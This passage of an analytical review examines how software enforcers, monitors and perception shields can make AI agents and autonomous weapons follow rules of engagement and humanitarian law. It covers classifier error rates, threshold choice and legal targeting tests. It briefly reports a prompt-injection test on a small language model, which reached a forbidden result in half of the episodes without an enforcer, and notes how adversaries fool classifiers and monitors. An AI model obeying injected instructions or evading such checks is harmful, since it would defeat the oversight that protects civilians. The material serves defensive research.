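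They then generated 400 evacuation sequences by varying distances, timings and permissions within seven of the original patterns. The full enforcer missed no violations and refused no legitimate sequences, which puts both error rates below about 2 per cent for sequences of this type. The generated tests also exposed a bug that the hand-written ones had missed, in which an early version of the enforcer refused all 33 attempts to open a legitimate channel after someone had granted the authority. A second set of tests, on supply convoys, gave the same results, but it copied the structure of the evacuation tests and so is not independent confirmation.

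The largest experiment ran 400 complete episodes with a scripted planner instead of a language model. The planner tried to minimise evacuation time and had no information about the rules on releasing records. Episodes varied in whether the fastest facility was permitted, whether any permitted facility was reachable, whether commanders had already authorised the release, and whether the record contained protected details. After a refusal, the planner used the stated reason to choose another facility or request the missing authority.

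| Measure | Without the enforcer | With the enforcer |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes with a violation | 77.0% | 0.0% |
| Episodes in which the record was delivered | 100% | 85.0% |
| Episodes with a refusal that still ended in a compliant delivery | Not applicable | 80.5% |

As in the care robot's tests, the zero mainly confirms that the program carries out its own rules. The other two results show more about the drawbacks of enforcement. The enforcer refused at least one call in 308 episodes. The planner recovered in 248 of them, typically with two extra tool calls and one more round of planning, and abandoned the other 60 because no permitted facility was reachable. Delivering those records would have broken the rules, so the fall from 100 to 85 per cent resulted from obeying them.

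The recovery rate would probably be lower in real operations. The script contained a correct response to each type of refusal, but a language model might not find it. Every planner that could reach a permitted facility also obtained the authority it needed, whereas a real headquarters might refuse or take an hour to answer.

A side experiment did use a language model, Llama 3.2 3B, which is very small by current standards, and ran only 12 episodes per condition. When the researchers inserted a malicious instruction into the model's input, the model reached the forbidden result in 6 of 12 episodes without the enforcer and in none with it. In ordinary episodes, it did so once without the enforcer and never with it. But the enforcer blocked an average of 4.6 calls per ordinary episode, compared with 2.4 per episode with the malicious instruction, so most of the blocked calls were in episodes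 where the model was unlikely to break a rule.

The three monitors are fast enough to use at runtime, taking an average of 5.2 microseconds per call on an Apple M4 Pro processor, excluding the time for the model and the network. MonPoly, an established monitoring tool, checked the time rules against the recorded evacuation sequences and found violations at the same six points as the time monitor. The spatial and textual monitors have had no such independent check.

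These results hold only if the enforcer checks every route to a forbidden effect, as any enforcer must, and the agent cannot issue its own authorisations.

### Rules given to a model as text

A simpler approach is to put the rules of engagement (ROE) in the model's prompt and ask a model whether the plan complies. *A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) tests this on a simulated military checkpoint with four gates, guarded by drones, ground vehicles and robots. Ten of the 30 written rules are ROE, such as a ban on lethal force unless sensors confirm hostile intent. The rest cover workflow and what each machine can do.

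When a command arrives, the system selects the three rules whose wording is most similar to it and adds them to the prompt, along with the position and status of each machine. The model returns a plan as a list of machines and commands. The same model, with a different prompt, then judges whether the plan follows the rules.

Selecting rules by similar wording and putting them in the model's prompt avoids translating them into logic, and it can handle terms such as "hostile intent" that nobody has defined precisely. But similar wording is a poor guide to which rules matter. In a simplified example from Solanki and colleagues, an unknown vehicle approaches the west gate, and the ban on lethal force is not among the three rules selected. The prompt also turns a ban on entering restricted zones without a verified threat into an instruction to protect the access points to those zones.

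The researchers gave ten commands to four small models, all compressed to four bits per parameter. Gemma-2B, the smallest, succeeded on all ten. LLaMA-3.1-8B succeeded on eight according to the judging model, but on seven when every rule had to be met exactly. Qwen-2.5-7B failed all the commands designed to test the rules directly. Average response times ranged from 4.17 to 6.79 seconds.

Gemma's perfect score is weak evidence of reliability, because ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 72 per cent. No command called for force, so the experiment did not test the ban on lethal force against a conflicting command. The clearest conflict was between a command to send every machine to the east gate and a rule that at least one machine stay at each gate. Some models obeyed the command and left the other gates uncovered. A few lines of ordinary code could count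 the machines at each gate and block such a plan every time.

Using a model to judge its own plan is also a weak check, for the same reason that a copy of a learned controller makes a poor backup. *GURU* argues that control requires a check that can refuse an action, and it tests one such check, a rules engine, by switching it off in a system that prepares airflow simulations. On 312 aircraft surfaces, the system's computational grids captured 98 per cent of the thin layer of air next to the surface with the rules engine on and 85 per cent with it off. Switching off two of the learned components caused larger drops, of 23 and 18 percentage points. The figures come from an older version of the system, and they measure engineering quality rather than obedience to orders. Testing the checkpoint system with and without its judging model would show whether the judge prevents any violations.

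A model's opinion could still be useful for rules that code cannot check, provided the enforcer treats it as a presumption. It could replace the cue words in Kekatos and colleagues' framework, especially if it came with a reliable estimate of how often it is wrong. *RepV* (Yang, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to produce such estimates. A language model judges whether plans follow written rules, a formal checker establishes the right answers, and a small network learns to predict when the model's judgement will match them. The network was right more than 90 per cent of the time on driving, navigation and drone-flight tasks, none of them military. The estimates are valid only for cases that resemble the ones used to calibrate them, and an enemy who writes a false evacuation request has good reason to make it unlike those cases.

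## What happens when the facts a rule needs come from a learned classifier?

Suppose a farmer is carrying a long-handled spade along a road, and a drone's classifier labels him "fighter". The enforcer has the rule "engage only fighters". It looks up the label, finds that the condition holds and allows the shot. Logicians call an argument valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not the premises are true. The enforcer's proof is valid and its log shows no violation, but it has let the drone kill a civilian. The law and the program contain different rules:

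$$\text{law: engage} \rightarrow \text{fighter} \qquad\quad \text{program: engage} \rightarrow \text{labelled fighter}$$

Obeying the program's rule guarantees obedience to the law's rule only if everyone labelled a fighter is one. (What makes a person a lawful target is a matter for the next section.)

Attackers acting on wrong information killed civilians long before classifiers existed. *The Overlooked Importance of Intelligence Analysis in IHL* lists misidentification as a cause of civilian casualties, separate from the incidental harm that an attacker foresees and accepts. But a classifier that mistakes spades for rifles may misidentify every farmer who carries a spade, on every drone that runs the same software.

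*Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) measured how many violations a monitor misses when it loses some of its facts. The monitor checks civilian AI agents and depends on an extractor, a pattern-matching program that detects categories of information in text. The researchers kept the rules the same and randomly deleted some of the extractor's findings. With nothing deleted, the monitor missed no violations. With 10 per cent deleted, it missed up to 12 per cent, depending on the type of violation, and with half deleted it missed up to 60 per cent. The cube-pushing robot arm described earlier had the same weakness.

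### Scores, thresholds and calibration

A classifier usually gives each label a score between 0 and 1, but a rule needs a yes or a no. Designers therefore choose a threshold, such as 0.9, and the enforcer treats any label whose score reaches it as a fact. A score of 0.91 then has the same effect as one of 0.999. The ethical governor used such a threshold.

A score is calibrated if it matches the observed frequency, so that 90 per cent of the people who score 0.9 are fighters. A neural network's raw scores are often not calibrated, so engineers adjust them using labelled data.

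Calibration holds only for a particular population. Suppose the developers calibrated the scores on test data in which half the people were fighters, and an armed force uses the classifier in a town where one person in 20 is a fighter. In the test data, fighters outnumbered civilians nine to one among people who scored 0.9. The town has 19 civilians for every fighter. Even if both groups look exactly as they did in the test, the ratio of fighters to civilians among people who score 0.9 in the town is 9 to 19, so someone with that score has only a 32 per cent chance of being a fighter.

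### Fifty fighters among a thousand people

If 50 of a town's 1,000 people are fighters, a classifier that is right 95 per cent of the time for each group will, on average, correctly flag 47.5 of them as fighters. It will also wrongly flag 5 per cent of the 950 civilians, which is another 47.5 people, so half of the 95 people flagged are civilians. A drone that engages all 95 satisfies the rule "engage only those classified as fighters" each time.

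The result depends heavily on the share of fighters in the population:

| Fighters among 1,000 people | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Civilian share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 475 | 25 | 5% |
| 200 | 190 | 40 | 17% |
| 50 | 47.5 | 47.5 | 50% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 49.5 | 84% |
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 100% |

The same classifier could therefore do well against an army in the field and badly in a town that most of the fighters have left.

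A formula that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) takes from Chouldechova's 2017 work on risk scores connects these quantities:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \cdot (1-\text{FNR})$$

Here *p* is the share of fighters in the population, FPR (the false-positive rate) is the share of civilians wrongly flagged, PPV (the positive predictive value) is the share of flagged people who are fighters, and FNR (the false-negative rate) is the share of fighters missed. Suppose a commander wants 90 per cent of the people flagged in this town to be fighters, with the classifier still missing only 5 per cent of fighters. The classifier can then wrongly flag at most 0.56 per cent of civilians, a ninth of its present rate.

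Rates that low are hard to reach. Axelsson pointed out in 2000 that software that searches network traffic for intruders has the same problem. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that most machine-learning detectors still wrongly flagged around one in 100 harmless events, and only a few reached one in 1,000.

By this formula, holding every district to the same standard also treats civilians unequally. If a neighbouring district has 200 fighters per 1,000 people and the commander again accepts 90 per cent, the permitted false-positive rate is 2.6 per cent, so a civilian there is nearly five times as likely to be wrongly flagged as one in the first town.

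Commanders and lawyers also need to check what a reported error rate measures. Statisticians use "false-positive rate" to mean the share of civilians who are flagged. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) uses a similar phrase to mean the share of flagged people who are civilians. In the town of 1,000, the first rate is 5 per cent and the second is 50 per cent.

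Lavender is the best-known case of such a figure. *+972 Magazine* reported in 2024 that Israel had used it to rate most of Gaza's 2.33 million residents from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to be militants. Wolf notes that the factual basis of the report is disputed. According to Altiorem's *The Use of the Lavender in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, reporting put the number of recommendations at about 37,000 and the error rate at around 10 per cent. If that rate is the share of flagged people who were not militants, the system wrongly flagged about 3,700 people. It can't be the share of civilians who were flagged, because the total would then have been far above 37,000.

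Raising the threshold lowers the civilian share, but the classifier misses more fighters. The next table shows this for the town with 50 fighters. It assumes that fighters' and civilians' scores follow bell curves of equal width, placed so that the second row matches the original classifier.

| Threshold | Share of civilians flagged | Civilians flagged | Fighters flagged | Fighters missed | Civilian share of those flagged |
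|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 15% | 142.5 | 49.4 | 0.6 | 74% |
| Middle | 5% | 47.5 | 47.5 | 2.5 | 50% |
| High | 1% | 9.5 | 41.6 | 8.4 | 19% |
| Very high | 0.1% | 1.0 | 29.0 | 21.0 | 3% |

The last row may suit a force that can tolerate missing 21 fighters, but showing that the classifier performs that well would take a lot of testing. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025), which tests a monitor for a driving system, reports no false alarms in 100 normal runs and calculates that the true rate could still be as high as 3.6 per cent. By the same method, showing a rate below 0.1 per cent would take roughly 3,700 error-free trials on civilians like those in the town.

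### Two checks on one camera

A designer might try to reduce errors by requiring two facts, such as "carrying a rifle" and "wearing a uniform". Suppose each check wrongly returns "yes" for 5 per cent of civilians. Multiplying the two rates gives a combined error rate of 0.25 per cent, or one civilian in 400, but this is valid only if the errors are independent.

Multiplying the error rates is correct only if the errors are independent, and here both checks use the same camera. Suppose glare spoils 5 per cent of the images. Each check is wrong 80 per cent of the time on a spoiled image and 1 per cent of the time on a clean one. Tested separately, each has an error rate of about 5 per cent. But both are wrong in about 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 3.2 per cent of cases, nearly 13 times the figure from multiplication. If the designer doesn't know how the errors are related, they can safely claim only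 that both checks fail together at most 5 per cent of the time, so the second check adds no guaranteed protection.

Errors in repeated looks through one camera are also correlated. In one run reported in *Taming Silent Failures*, the vision network missed a clearly visible pedestrian for 12 consecutive frames because of glare. If the network had missed each frame independently with 5 per cent probability, 12 misses in a row would practically never happen.

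Sensors that fail for different reasons help more than extra checks on the same image. For instance, glare that blinds a camera doesn't affect radar. Developers still need to test the checks together, because they can't tell from the separate error rates how often the checks will be wrong at the same time.

### A set of labels instead of one

Conformal prediction replaces a single label with a set of labels that is likely to include the right one. Engineers take labelled images that the classifier did not train on and, for each one, record how poorly the classifier scored the true label, for example as 1 minus its score. With 99 images and a target of 95 per cent, they use the 95th-smallest figure as a cutoff. For a new image, the set contains every label whose figure is no higher than the cutoff.

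The classifier might produce the label set {troop truck} for a clear image and {troop truck, bus} for a dusty one. The enforcer permits an action only if the rules allow it for every label in the set, so it would block a shot at the vehicle in the dusty image.

The method guarantees that the set contains the true label with at least the chosen probability, however poor the classifier is, though a poor classifier produces larger sets. The guarantee assumes that the new images and the calibration images are exchangeable, which roughly means that nobody could tell them apart if they were shuffled together. The guarantee is also an average over all images. If 1 per cent of vehicles are ambulances, the sets could omit "ambulance" for every ambulance and still contain the true label 99 per cent of the time.

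In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) built a shield for a simulated aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. The shield allows only actions that are safe for every label in a set, which is built to contain the true label at a chosen confidence level. Raising that level enlarged the sets, which made the aircraft less likely to leave the taxiway but more likely to get stuck because no action was safe for every label.

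They could not prove a safety guarantee for the whole system, because the calibration images represent what the camera captures without a shield. The shield restricts the aircraft's movements, so the aircraft visits different positions and the camera captures different images. An enforcer on a drone could have a similar effect if it refused shots at long range and the planner responded by flying closer.

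### Shields that allow for perception error

Another approach keeps a probability for each possible state of the world and updates it after every reading. In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) also allow for uncertainty about the classifier's error rates. Because test data are finite, they estimate a range for each rate instead of a single figure. Their shield permits an action only if the probability that it is safe reaches a threshold under every combination of values in those ranges.

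Their worked example can be restated for a drone. Before the latest reading, the probability that a truck is military is between 40 and 60 per cent. The classifier outputs "military" for 70 to 90 per cent of military trucks and for 20 to 40 per cent of civilian ones. When it outputs "military" for this truck, the probability rises to between 54 and 87 per cent. If the threshold is 60 per cent, the shield blocks the shot because the probability could be as low as 54 per cent. A shield that used the midpoint of each range would calculate 73 per cent and allow the shot.

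The guarantee has several conditions. With a chosen level of confidence, usually 95 per cent, the true error rates lie within the estimated ranges. If they do, the probability of staying safe for *H* steps is at least

$$(\beta\gamma)^H$$

where β is the shield's threshold and γ is the probability that an action the rules allow keeps the system safe for one more step. Even with γ equal to 1 and a threshold of 95 per cent, the guaranteed probability of 20 safe steps in a row is only 36 per cent. Actual safety may be much higher, but the theorem doesn't promise it.

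Scarbro and Mangal tested several shields on four simulated tasks, with 200 runs for each setting. The taxiing task used error rates from real perception data, and each shield used the threshold that gave it the fewest failures. A taxiing run failed if the aircraft strayed too far from the centreline or turned too far off course, and got stuck if the shield blocked every action.

| What the shield uses | Failed | Stuck | Completed safely |
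|---|---|---|---|
| The current reading only | 8.5% | 91.5% | 0% |
| All readings, with one estimate of each error rate | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
| All readings, with the worst case in each range | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |

Allowing for the worst case reduced failures by ten percentage points, but the shield could not make up for poor perception, and the aircraft still failed in a quarter of the runs. In a pole-balancing task, where each reading almost identified the true state, every shield completed 97 to 99 per cent of runs safely at its best setting, so the more elaborate method added almost nothing.

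A separate comparison used different perception data for the taxiing task. A conformal shield failed in 12.5 per cent of runs and got stuck in 85.5 per cent, while the worst-case shield failed in 32 per cent and got stuck in 46 per cent. An aircraft that gets stuck can't finish taxiing, but a drone can often hold fire with little loss. An armed force might therefore prefer the conformal shield's cautious setting for a drone, though probably not for a ship's missile defence.

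### Unfamiliar inputs and referral to a person

A classifier trained on trucks and buses will still assign one of its labels to a combine harvester, sometimes with a high score. Detectors for unfamiliar inputs are meant to catch this. A typical one measures how far a new image is from the training images, usually by comparing the network's internal features, and flags the image if the distance exceeds a cutoff. Engineers can set the cutoff so that the detector rarely flags familiar images, but a detector that catches one set of unfamiliar images isn't guaranteed to catch others.

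A monitor can also check whether the classifier's outputs are consistent over time. The monitor in *Taming Silent Failures* detected that the vision network had missed the pedestrian because someone tracked at close range had vanished from the network's output without leaving the area. The network had given no sign of a problem. In 100 difficult scenarios, the monitor missed two of the network's failures, which the researchers attributed to gaps in the monitor's specification.

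Every false alarm from a monitor switches off perception that was working. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) therefore assesses monitors on the dangerous errors they prevent and on how much useful operation they interrupt.

A rule can use these warnings only if the classifier can report "unknown". Zheng and colleagues recommend that the interface between a neural network and a rule also include the evidence for a label, how long the label remains valid and the conditions in which the network is reliable. The enforcer can then block the action or send it to a person, as the staff-agent framework did with its presumed violations.

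Referring a case to a person helps only if that person can find the classifier's errors. Wolf distinguishes between looking again at the same data and checking something the classifier did not use. He doubts that an operator under time pressure could retrace a calculation with many features. Checking an additional fact is more promising, but the fact has to help distinguish fighters from civilians. Lavender's operators reportedly checked only that the target was male. In the town of 1,000, if all the fighters and half the flagged civilians are men, that check still leaves 71 people flagged, about 24 of them civilians.

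Operators may also trust the machine too much (automation bias) or misread its accuracy. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the example of a breast cancer test that detects 80 per cent of cancers and correctly clears 90 per cent of healthy women. If 1 per cent of the women screened have cancer, only about 7 per cent of those who test positive have it. Physicians asked for that figure often give the 80 per cent detection rate instead. An officer who hears that a classifier is "95 per cent accurate" could just as easily assume that 95 per cent of the targets it flags are real.

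### When the enemy chooses the errors

Each of these methods relies on field data resembling the data used to build or test it. The exact assumption varies:

| Method | What it provides | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | A score of 0.9 means a 90% chance | The same mix of people, who look the same |
| Conformal prediction | The set contains the true label at the chosen rate | New images are exchangeable with the calibration images |
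| Probabilistic shield | A minimum probability of staying safe | The true error rates lie within the estimated ranges, and the model of how the system moves is correct |
| Detector for unfamiliar inputs | A warning, at a rate measured in tests | Dangerous inputs look different from the training data |
| Referral to a person | A second judgement | The person has time and independent information |

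Weather, a new theatre of war or a different season can break these assumptions by accident. An enemy can break them on purpose.

*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), a paper on radio networks, explains why earlier guarantees for imperfect monitors do not cover deliberate interference. Those guarantees assume that the monitor's errors are random and that engineers can measure their rate. If an adversary corrupts the monitor's inputs, the measured rate no longer predicts how often the monitor will fail. A camouflage pattern that defeats the classifier in 2 per cent of test images may defeat it every time once the enemy has painted that pattern on every truck.

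The perception shields face the same limit. In one version of their experiment, Scarbro and Mangal searched for the error rates that would cause the most failures. The worst-case shield's failure rate on the taxiing task rose only slightly, from 25.5 to 27 per cent of runs, though it got stuck more often. But they searched only within the ranges estimated from the test data, and an enemy has no reason to keep the error rates within those ranges.

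Decoys are a particular problem for detectors of unfamiliar inputs. An inflatable tank looks like the tanks in the training data, so a detector that searches for strange images may miss it, and the attacker may waste only a missile. If the enemy moves rockets in an ordinary bus, the classifier may correctly output "bus" and the rule will protect the vehicle. Once the attacker learns of this and lowers the threshold for flagging buses, the classifier will flag more buses full of passengers.

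Fighters who hide can raise the civilian share of those flagged even if civilians' behaviour stays the same. Wolf notes that members of armed groups may deliberately hide the features that would identify them. In reports about Lavender, such features include changing phones often and belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant. Suppose the fighters in the town learn which habits the classifier uses, and only 10 of the 50 still match. The classifier flags those 10 and the same 47.5 civilians as before, so 83 per cent of those flagged are now civilians. The enforcer would have no sign of this, because the rule, the threshold and the scores of those flagged could all look normal.

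### Who sets the threshold?

The law does not set a numerical probability. The Protocol's rules on verification and doubt don't say how much doubt is enough. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, compares the answers that states and the ICRC have given:

| Source | How certain the attacker must be |
|---|---|
| ICRC commentary | Even slight doubt calls for more information |
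| France and Spain | "Reasonable certainty" |
| Norway | More likely than not |
| United Kingdom | The target gets the benefit only of "substantial doubt" |
| United States | An honest, good-faith belief, not "mere speculation" |

The United States is not a party to the Protocol, but the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* explains that the Pentagon's law-of-war manual now also presumes that a person is a civilian unless information assessed in good faith indicates otherwise.

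Norway's standard is the easiest to turn into a number, because "more likely than not" means above 50 per cent. In the town of 1,000, exactly half of the flagged people are fighters, so a flag alone would not meet even that standard, although the classifier is right 95 per cent of the time. The other standards don't correspond to a specific number, and lawyers who agree on the words "reasonable certainty" might set the threshold at 80 per cent or 99 per cent.

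Someone therefore has to choose, and the choice implies a judgement about the relative cost of the two errors. Suppose wrongly killing a civilian is *c* times as bad as letting a fighter go. A shot at a person who is a fighter with probability *p* then does more good than harm only if

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

A threshold of 0.5 implies that killing a civilian and sparing a combatant are equally bad. A threshold of 0.9 implies that killing the civilian is nine times as bad, and 0.99 implies 99 times. A programmer who enters 0.9 has chosen that ratio, perhaps without realising it. Vestner argues in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* that AI is making targeting law more mechanical and more "objective". A threshold applies the same standard to everyone, but that standard is still somebody's opinion about what a civilian's life is worth in military terms.

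Wolf leaves the choice of threshold to the commander, who must weigh the civilians a stricter one would save against the fighters it would miss. In his example, the system flags only people who match every feature in a profile. One flagged person in 100 is then a civilian, but the system misses half the real targets. Accepting a 90 per cent match would find more fighters but also flag more civilians. Wolf starts from the view that the force should measure its error rate, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a further precaution is worth the military advantage it gives up.

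Sari goes further and rejects the search for a fixed threshold. In his view, the certainty required depends on the military advantage of the attack and the risk posed by a mistake. Attacking a crew about to launch a rocket at a city might require less certainty than attacking a lone sentry. If he is right, any single threshold will be too strict for some targets and too loose for others. Varying the threshold by target would require an estimate of each target's military value, which the classifier cannot supply.

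## Can the rule of distinction be formalised?

Even an enforcer with a complete and correct description of everything physically present would need a rule that connects those facts to the law's categories. According to the ICRC, attackers may directly target only combatants, fighters, civilians directly participating in hostilities, and military objectives.

A program can check whether something belongs to one of these categories in three ways. It can look the thing up in an existing record, such as a list of hospitals. It can observe what is happening now, such as a man firing a gun. It can also infer intention, which is what someone plans to do or means by an act. Perfect sensors would make the observations reliable, but they wouldn't keep the records up to date or reveal anyone's plans.

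### The two-part test for objects

Article 52(2) sets two conditions for a military objective: an effective contribution to the enemy's military action, and a definite military advantage from attacking the object at that moment. Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target*, a legal guide to recent strikes in Ukraine, Russia and the Gulf, stresses that an attacker may not presume one from the other. For an object *x* at time *t*, the rule might read

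$$\text{engage}(x,t) \rightarrow \neg\text{listed}(x) \land (\text{nature} \lor \text{location} \lor \text{use} \lor \text{purpose}) \land \text{advantage}(x,t)$$

where each of the four predicates in the middle is true only if the contribution is effective.

| Predicate | Meaning | How a program could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Listed | The object is on a list of protected sites | Look-up |
| Nature | The object is inherently military, like a tank | Observation of its type, then a look-up in a list of types |
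| Location | Its position matters, like a bridge on a supply route | Observation of the terrain, and an inference about where the enemy plans to move |
| Use | It supports military action now | Observation if the use is visible, otherwise inference |
| Purpose | The enemy intends to use it for military action | Inference about intention |
| Advantage | Attacking it now would help the attacker militarily | Inference about the enemy's plans, and a look-up of the attacker's own |

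An effective contribution needs a real link to the enemy's military action, though it need not be direct or indispensable. An advantage is not definite if it is hypothetical, and it is not military if it consists only of economic damage or pressure to negotiate. The result of either part of the test can change over time. A bridge used to move shells yesterday may be a civilian object today, so the enforcer has to repeat the test for every strike.

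### Lists of protected sites

Some protected objects are easy to check for because they stay in one place and their locations are on record. The Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Protected objects and property* lists specially protected categories, including medical units, cultural objects, places of worship, and dams and other works that contain dangerous forces. An armed force can put such places on a no-strike list, a register of locations that its members may not attack without special approval. The enforcer then only has to compare the aim point with the list.

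A match with the list is a good reason to block the strike, even though a site such as a hospital can lose its protection, because a person can then review the case. But the absence of a match doesn't show that the target is a military objective. Just Security points out that there is no agreed list of civilian objects, because the law defines them as everything that is not a military objective. A bakery, for example, can be a civilian object without being on any list.

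Records also go out of date. On 28 February 2026, missiles hit a primary school in Minab, Iran. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian harm, counted at least 157 dead, most of them children. Two sources told Reuters (2026) that the strike may have resulted from the US using outdated targeting data. *Iran* (Human Rights Watch, 2026) cites reports that a US military investigation had reached the same preliminary finding. As of June, the United States had not officially admitted causing civilian harm. If the reports are right, an enforcer that looked up the target's status in the same data would have allowed the strike, however good its sensors.

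According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, although the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts about it. An enforcer could turn such an alert into a block, with a rule much like the ten-minute authorisation:

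$$\text{engage} \rightarrow \mathsf{once}_{\le 30\text{ days}}\,\text{verified}$$

This would make someone update the entry. It would not make them look at the site, since any entry marked "verified" satisfies the formula.

### Bridges, power stations and warehouses

Most disputes concern objects that soldiers and civilians share. In one respect these are easier to encode than they seem, because the programmer needs no threshold for the military share of the use. A power station that supplies a command post makes an effective contribution even if civilians consume nearly all of its output. (The harm to those civilians counts under proportionality, the subject of the next section.)

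The advantage is harder to establish. Suppose 2 per cent of a power station's output goes to an air-defence headquarters. Perfect sensors could trace the cable and measure the current. But if the headquarters has diesel generators that start within seconds, destroying the station may gain the attacker nothing, and then the station is not a military objective. The attacker would gain an advantage if it had planned a raid for the seconds before the generators start, or if the enemy needed the diesel for its tanks. A commander can enter the attacker's own plan as a fact, but someone has to infer the enemy's plans.

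Two strikes in Russia raise a similar problem about use and purpose. In July 2026, Ukrainian drones reportedly hit two warehouses belonging to Wildberries, the country's largest online retailer, and killed eight employees. President Zelensky said the warehouses supplied drone components. According to Just Security's analysis, a warehouse that regularly passes components to military customers is in military use, but one that only stocks ordinary components the army might buy one day remains civilian. The stock could be identical in both cases, so the evidence has to come from contracts, delivery records and what the army intends to order.

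Someone also has to decide what counts as one object. In a fuel depot, each tank is a separate object, and only the tanks in military use can be military objectives. If an army stores equipment in one corner of a warehouse, most lawyers treat the whole building as the objective. A minority would limit it to that corner, provided the attacker can identify and hit the corner alone. Two programmers with the same sensor data could therefore draw different boundaries around the target.

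The law requires a separate assessment of each object, even though one rule for a whole class would be simpler to write. Just Security's *On Ambassador Waltz’s Defense of Potential Law of War Violations* quotes President Trump's threat to destroy "every single Power Plant, and every single Bridge, in Iran". An enforcer that marked every power station as a military objective would encode the same error of treating a whole class as targetable without assessing each object.

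Lawyers also disagree about the test. *Two distinct reasons striking Iran's power plants is lawful* (2026) defends such strikes, and a later post, *There may be legal basis for striking parts of Iran's electrical grid* (2026), extends the argument to stations that support the war without directly powering combat operations. The later post also argues that cutting the power could hamper Iranian forces in crowded cities without dropping bombs among civilians. Tom Dannenbaum, a law professor at Stanford, takes a narrower view in *Countdown to War Crimes?* (Fareed's Global Briefing, 2026), saying that a power station needs a "tight connection" to the enemy's military objectives and capacities.

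States also disagree about whether objects that sustain the enemy's war effort economically, such as oil for export, are military objectives. The United States counts them, while most states consider the link too remote. A US enforcer and an ally's could therefore classify the same oil terminal differently, even if both had a complete description of the terminal and its customers.

### Propane tanks in Zaporizhzhia

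On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. Kramer (2026) reports in the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that human operators had programmed the drone to fly there. Near the station, its software reportedly chose the exact target, most likely propane tanks, because it had learned to recognise them.

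These are the findings of Ukrainian military commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage. Russia has not publicly confirmed them (Outlook India, 2026). Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the evidence in the Times report. The drone was one of about six flying together without transmitting radio signals, and none had antennas for contact with an operator. Investigators also found Nvidia minicomputers and said the code showed which types of target the drone had learned to attack. Ukrainian officials showed reporters two other drones from the attacks, but the article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed three people.

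Suppose the findings are right and the software correctly recognised a propane tank. A tank that stores fuel for enemy forces can be a military objective because of its use, while an identical tank that supplies motorists is a civilian object. To distinguish them, the drone would need data on who uses the fuel and whether destroying the tank would hamper the enemy's forces, and the reported design supplies neither. An enforcer with the rule "engage only propane tanks" would have allowed the attack and recorded a correct label.

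People chose the petrol station as a target, so the software was not the only problem. Local air-defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming its autonomous drones at pumps and propane tanks, as well as at military recruitment centres. If the operators had no evidence that the station was in military use, the attack was unlawful however well the drone recognised tanks. The deaths came from the collision with the wall, so they aren't evidence that the software misidentified anything.

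### Soldiers, and civilians who take part

Members of the enemy's armed forces are lawful targets whether they are firing, driving or asleep, except for medical and religious personnel. To decide when a civilian is taking a direct part in hostilities, the ICRC's *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2009) gives three elements, all of which an act must meet:

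- **Threshold of harm.** The act is likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or objects that have protection from direct attack.
- **Direct causation.** The act, or a coordinated military operation of which it is an integral part, causes the harm directly.
- **Belligerent nexus.** As Diakonia's *Principle of distinction* restates it, the act is designed to cause that harm in support of one party and to the detriment of another.

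For a person, the rule might read

$$\text{engage} \rightarrow \big(\text{member} \lor (\text{harm} \land \text{causation} \land \text{nexus})\big) \land \neg\text{out of the fight}$$

| Predicate | How a program could check it |
|---|---|
| Member | Look-up in records that the enemy holds; in practice, observation of a uniform |
| Harm | Observation of the act, and a prediction of its effects |
| Causation | Observation in simple cases, otherwise an inference about the wider operation |
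| Nexus | Inference about intention |
| Out of the fight | Observation of capture, injury or a surrender signal, and sometimes an inference about what the person means |

Whether causation is direct can depend on a journey's destination. The guidance treats a civilian who drives ammunition to a firing position at the front as taking a direct part in hostilities, but not one who drives it from a factory to a port. The truck itself is a military objective in both cases. The driver, truck and cargo might look exactly the same on both journeys until the routes diverge.

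Nexus is harder still to formalise. Suppose a man on a roof phones someone to say that six army trucks are passing the mill. He is taking part in hostilities if he is directing a mortar crew, but not if he is telling his sister to keep the children indoors. Even perfect sensors might record the same words in both cases. To limit the problem, the guidance bases nexus on the purpose of the act instead of the person's private motives. But under the same guidance, a driver who doesn't know that his van contains a bomb is not taking part, so what a person knows can still matter.

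The guidance is not binding, and some of the experts the ICRC consulted later criticised it. One dispute concerns how long a civilian remains a target. Take a farmer who lays mines on several nights and works his fields by day. On the ICRC's reading, he loses protection when he sets out to lay a mine and regains it once he has returned. The Pentagon's law-of-war manual refuses such "revolving door" protection to people who take part repeatedly. A program could express that view with the "since" operator:

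$$\neg\text{quit}\;\;\mathsf{S}\;\;\text{fought}$$

The farmer then remains a target as long as he has not quit since he last fought. The formula is short, but checking whether he has quit requires inferring his intention. A farmer working in his field looks the same whether he has given up fighting or is waiting until dark to fight again.

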